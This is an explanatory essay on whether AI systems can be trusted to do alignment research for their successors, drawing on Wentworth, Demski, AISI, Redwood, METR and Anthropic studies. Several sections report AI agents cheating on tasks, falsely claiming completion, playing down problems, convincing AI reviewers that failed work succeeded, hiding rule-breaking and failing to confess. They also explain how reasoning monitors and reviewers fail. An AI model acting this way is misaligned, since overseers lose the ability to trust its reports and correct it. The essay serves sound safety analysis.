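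The ratio comes from the assumption that the later stage is far more dangerous. If each stage carried a 50 percent risk, doubling the odds of surviving either one would raise the overall chance of survival from 25 to about 33 percent, and the two kinds of spending would be equally good. The model also assumes that control makes only the early stage safer. If control stopped an AI from sabotaging alignment research, it would also reduce the later risk, which is one reason the answer depends on how likely scheming is.

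The model also leaves out the possibility that people stop racing toward superintelligence. AI systems built along the way might produce convincing evidence that the race is dangerous, and companies might then slow down without having solved alignment. A reader who returned to the post a year later still valued it as a description of failure through slop, but thought it gave this possibility too little weight.

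### Is slop just a sign of weak AI?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, found Wentworth's scenario plausible and asked what would prevent it. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025), he describes asking language models for new mathematical proofs and getting plausible arguments that assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. As the models improved, he needed longer to find the errors. Those models are long out of date, and Demski notes that in mathematics one can ask for a proof that a computer can check. His broader concern is that models become convincing faster than they become truthful.

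Demski proposes that safety researchers work on making AI more coherent. A coherent AI would use what it knows in every context where it matters, recognise the limits of its knowledge, and correct its errors instead of defending them. He suggests borrowing from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Many safety researchers would normally keep such work secret because it would also make AI more capable, but Demski thinks it may be better to publish. He imagines that the work could lead a future model to assess its own proposals realistically instead of persuading everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures.

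One reader replied that an AI that produces slop is almost the same as an AI that does not work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so it could never turn itself into a superintelligence. Making AI less sloppy would then just mean making it more powerful, which brings the danger closer. The reader also thought slop made little difference, because an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than one that need not be aligned. People will therefore probably be able to build the dangerous kind first, whether their AI gives them a false solution or reports that it has none.

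Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works now, but not what it will do later. They can discard the ones that fail immediately and keep the ones that seem to work, including some that cause trouble later. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magical after a few simple examples, then lose nearly all enthusiasm over the next few hours. With better tools, that might take months or years. He compared the edge of such an AI's competence to a cliff. The AI does very well on the tasks people can test, so they expect it to do well on harder ones, and neither they nor the AI may notice where its ability ends.

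This explains how an AI could be good enough to build its successor and still give bad advice on aligning it. It does not show that publishing Demski's research would be wise. The reader thought the main thing AI still lacks to become a dangerous superintelligence is a correct understanding of complex subjects, so any progress against slop would speed up the danger just as much. Demski accepted that his research would probably speed up AI in general. He also said his case depends partly on companies listening when an AI answers "I don't know". He agreed that if they would go ahead regardless, sharing almost anything that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

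## Whether one AI generation can catch the failures of the next

Wentworth's path to disaster has two stages, but the bootstrapping plan may have many. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth argues that the extra stages leave the same difficulty in place, even though small steps might seem to remove the danger because no generation would have to solve a problem far above its own level. The last AI before superintelligence has to work out how to align it, the AI before that has to get its successor to do so, and so on back to the people who start the chain.

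One commenter thought Wentworth had set the target too high. They believed that each generation only has to build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, and that this is notably easier than aligning superintelligence.

Even so, smaller steps are not automatically safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes ten steps, that each has a 95 percent chance of producing a sound successor, and that one failure ruins everything after it. The chance that the whole chain holds is

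0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the company halves the size of every step and this halves the risk of each, it takes twenty steps that each have a 97.5 percent chance of success, and the chance that all of them succeed is still about 60 percent. Smaller steps help only if halving a step more than halves its risk. That is plausible when abilities grow gradually, because people and the current AI can study a weak form of each new ability before a strong form appears. It is less plausible when an ability appears suddenly, because the whole jump will fall within one step, however small the others are.

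### When a method stops working

Wentworth expects most methods for aligning current AI to stop working after even fairly minor changes in how AI works. His example starts with models that reason in text before they answer, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. People can check that text for signs of deception. He then imagines that progress comes from making the reasoning longer by several factors of ten, until it resembles the written record of an entire simulated society.

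Nobody could then read more than a small fraction of it. Spot checks would help little, because the meaning of each passage depends on so much else, and summarizing it all accurately would itself be a hard research problem. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, so an alarm triggered by such talk would go off all the time. The words would also be a poor guide to what the system did. Wentworth compares the system to a charity whose staff constantly discuss reducing poverty while its work has quite different effects.

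The example is a thought experiment about one safety method, and the problem it describes would affect tests of a system's behavior less than attempts to read its reasoning. A commenter who had discussed the subject with Wentworth in person added that developers can choose how many such minds to run and how to run them. But in the example, the method fails because developers did more of something they were already doing, which requires neither a new kind of AI nor a hostile one.

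### Judging a successor by proxy

The UK AI Security Institute's researchers reach a similar conclusion in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* by looking at the decision a company makes at each handover. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming. Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and estimate

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps produce the estimate for Agent N+2. So the assessment of Agent N+1 has to cover both its own behaviour and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

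Bowkis and colleagues think these estimates will be hard to check, partly because nobody can measure alignment directly. A company has to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, and readings from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much the proxies reveal about alignment. Capabilities researchers have an easier time because a benchmark usually measures something close to what they want.

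Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each of which gives some reason to think that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Ten independent reasons would be reassuring, but these could all fail together if the papers rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave. The overall estimate could then be badly overconfident, even if every paper is correct given its stated uncertainty.

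Human researchers make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the aether carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Physics could correct that error later, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead the company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot than human ones:

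- Training on human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents with the same weights, training and data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence can hide more complicated connections.
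- A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

These are reasons to expect trouble, but the paper contains no experiment that measures how much trouble to expect. The same researchers also look for remedies. Developers could train an agent on a related task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design good honesty tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn the wrong lesson, and nobody will be able to tell from its scores.

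Developers could instead break a difficult judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person has to settle only one small point. Some of these points would still call for judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different model. Existing schemes also have no good way to combine correlated probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new schemes on research that people finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the right answers but the model doesn't.

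### Five reviewers with one blind spot

A company could ask several AI systems to review each safety assessment. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20 percent of fatal errors. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same error only

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

of the time, or 0.032 percent. If they share a single blind spot, all five miss the same 20 percent. It takes much less overlap than that to spoil the benefit.

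| | Each reviewer misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 0.032% |
| Shared blind spot covering 5% of errors, other mistakes independent | 20% | 5% |
| All mistakes shared | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, five reviewers let through more than 150 times as many fatal errors as five independent reviewers would. A hundred more reviewers of the same kind would still miss the 5 percent. Each reviewer does equally well alone in all three rows, so the company cannot use individual performance to tell which row describes its reviewers.

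Buck Shlegeris and Wentworth argued about a small version of this problem in the comments on the January 2025 post. Shlegeris imagined asking an AI that might occasionally lie for a number that would take a person eight hours to work out. He proposed making the AI justify its answer, then asking again in different words. He thought even a brilliant liar would struggle to give matching explanations for the same wrong number.

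Wentworth replied that the wrong answers would not be random. A question often has a natural mistake in it, or most human experts believe something false and training has rewarded the model for agreeing with them. Both runs would then give the same wrong answer for the same plausible reasons. He claimed only that solving this problem would take more than asking twice, not that it would be very hard. Another commenter suggested predicting where the natural mistakes are likely to be and checking those points closely.

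Bowkis and colleagues propose looking for shared blind spots by having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would reveal some blind spots, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to hide. The detector in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments had the same limitation, as it worked well only on planted misbehaviour.

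### Breakthroughs in mathematics and slop in alignment

Wentworth predicted that AI would make checkable breakthroughs in other fields while still producing slop in alignment. The first half has come true. The model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

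The second half is harder to test, because people cannot count slop if they cannot tell it from good work. Some evidence comes from people who use AI for research and check its output unusually closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, describes his experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects, often with many agents working unsupervised. The models frequently stopped early, said they had finished, and played down problems, especially on tasks that no program could easily check. He thought they were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it.

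In one case, Greenblatt asked for questions that took several steps to answer, and the AI wrote questions that gave away an intermediate step. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately named the flaw.

Adding an AI reviewer helped, but the agents' reports sometimes persuaded it that failed work had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better than honest runs that had achieved more. With prompts and checks designed for the specific problem, he resolved about 80 percent of one difficulty and 50 percent of another. Reviews also seemed to become less reliable when agents had used similar reviews to guide their work, as one would expect if the agents were learning what satisfied the reviewer.

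Greenblatt thinks these habits came mainly from poor rewards in training, and he does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He expects a future he calls "Slopolis", where even highly capable AI does poor work that looks good in areas people cannot easily check. He says his concern is close to Wentworth's, but he is more optimistic that some company employees will notice the problem and that countermeasures will help. He also worries that managing the bootstrapping plan is open-ended, confusing and hard to check, so AI may be worst at the task that everything else depends on.

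His account is based only on his own work with models that have since been replaced, and he used them in ways that made failures more likely. In April he gave a 70 percent chance that the specific problems he saw would shrink greatly within a year, or at least stop being among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar failures would very likely persist on the hardest tasks to check.

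Figures from December fit the hopeful part of this forecast. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. So developers can evidently build capable agents that rarely cheat where testers can recognise cheating. The figures are much weaker evidence about the conceptual work that worries Greenblatt most. Cheating rates can vary a good deal with the type of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found unprompted cheating in 30.5 percent of open-ended research tasks and 2.9 percent of narrowly specified ones.

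People also can't count on a model to confess, although the models in Greenblatt's projects mostly did when he asked directly. In experiments from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the rules.

### Alignment research with a scoreboard

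In the most encouraging result, AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. Chen and colleagues assigned five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. It would then train a small model for about half an hour and send it to a separate program for scoring.

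For each benchmark, the program worked out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raised a score from 40 to 70 percent closed half the gap to 100 percent. The program combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would get 43 percent, while an ordinary average would give it 63. This made it hard for an agent to do well by exploiting a single test.

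For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

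Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents could try repeatedly, and their winning score was the best of roughly 150, so some of their lead is luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs in which monitors caught cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others had hidden that they were breaking a rule.

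The study also contains a small version of the bootstrapping plan. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model came close to the released model's alignment scores with only about 2,400 training examples. But they measured only the ten failures they set out to fix, all of which people already knew how to test. They chose such failures partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks where human judgement is unreliable. Their result is good evidence that AI can do alignment research when people can measure the results, so "slop in alignment" is too broad a prediction. It does not show that AI could find a failure that nobody had thought of, or one that would first appear in a more capable model.

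### Choosing between research proposals

Someone also has to decide which research is worth doing, and they can't decide that from benchmark scores. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can make such decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident about their preference and the scores differed by at least two points.

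Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Almost all the other models scored too close to 50 percent to be distinguished from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score is weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing 69 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people.

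Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and the experts may be wrong. Before discussion, and without the later filtering, their estimated agreement with one another was only 53 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that shared every blind spot of the researchers it was imitating could also score 100 percent. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence for the bootstrapping plan than a low score is against it.

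The weakness also appears outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The AI agents used only work published up to the end of 2025. Experts who did not know which were which found that the AI proposals fell short most in how likely they were to succeed and least in presentation, which is roughly what Wentworth means by slop.

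The second half of his prediction is best supported for work that is hard to check, whatever the field. Greenblatt saw AI oversell such work, and TASTE suggests that AI would be a poor judge of it. Neither study documented a competent team accepting a false solution to a major alignment problem, which is the step by which slop would lead to disaster.

### Low risk for a reason that may expire

Companies already make judgements like the ones Bowkis and colleagues describe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The bootstrapping blind spot threatens this kind of inference, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes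 Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument in October for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

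The models' limits may not last. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to private data. It again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

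Under the bootstrapping plan, a company makes each AI more capable than the last, so it cannot keep trusting the next one on the grounds that its capabilities are limited. It would need strong evidence that its safeguards work or that the AI is aligned, and METR did not find enough evidence of either in Anthropic's case.
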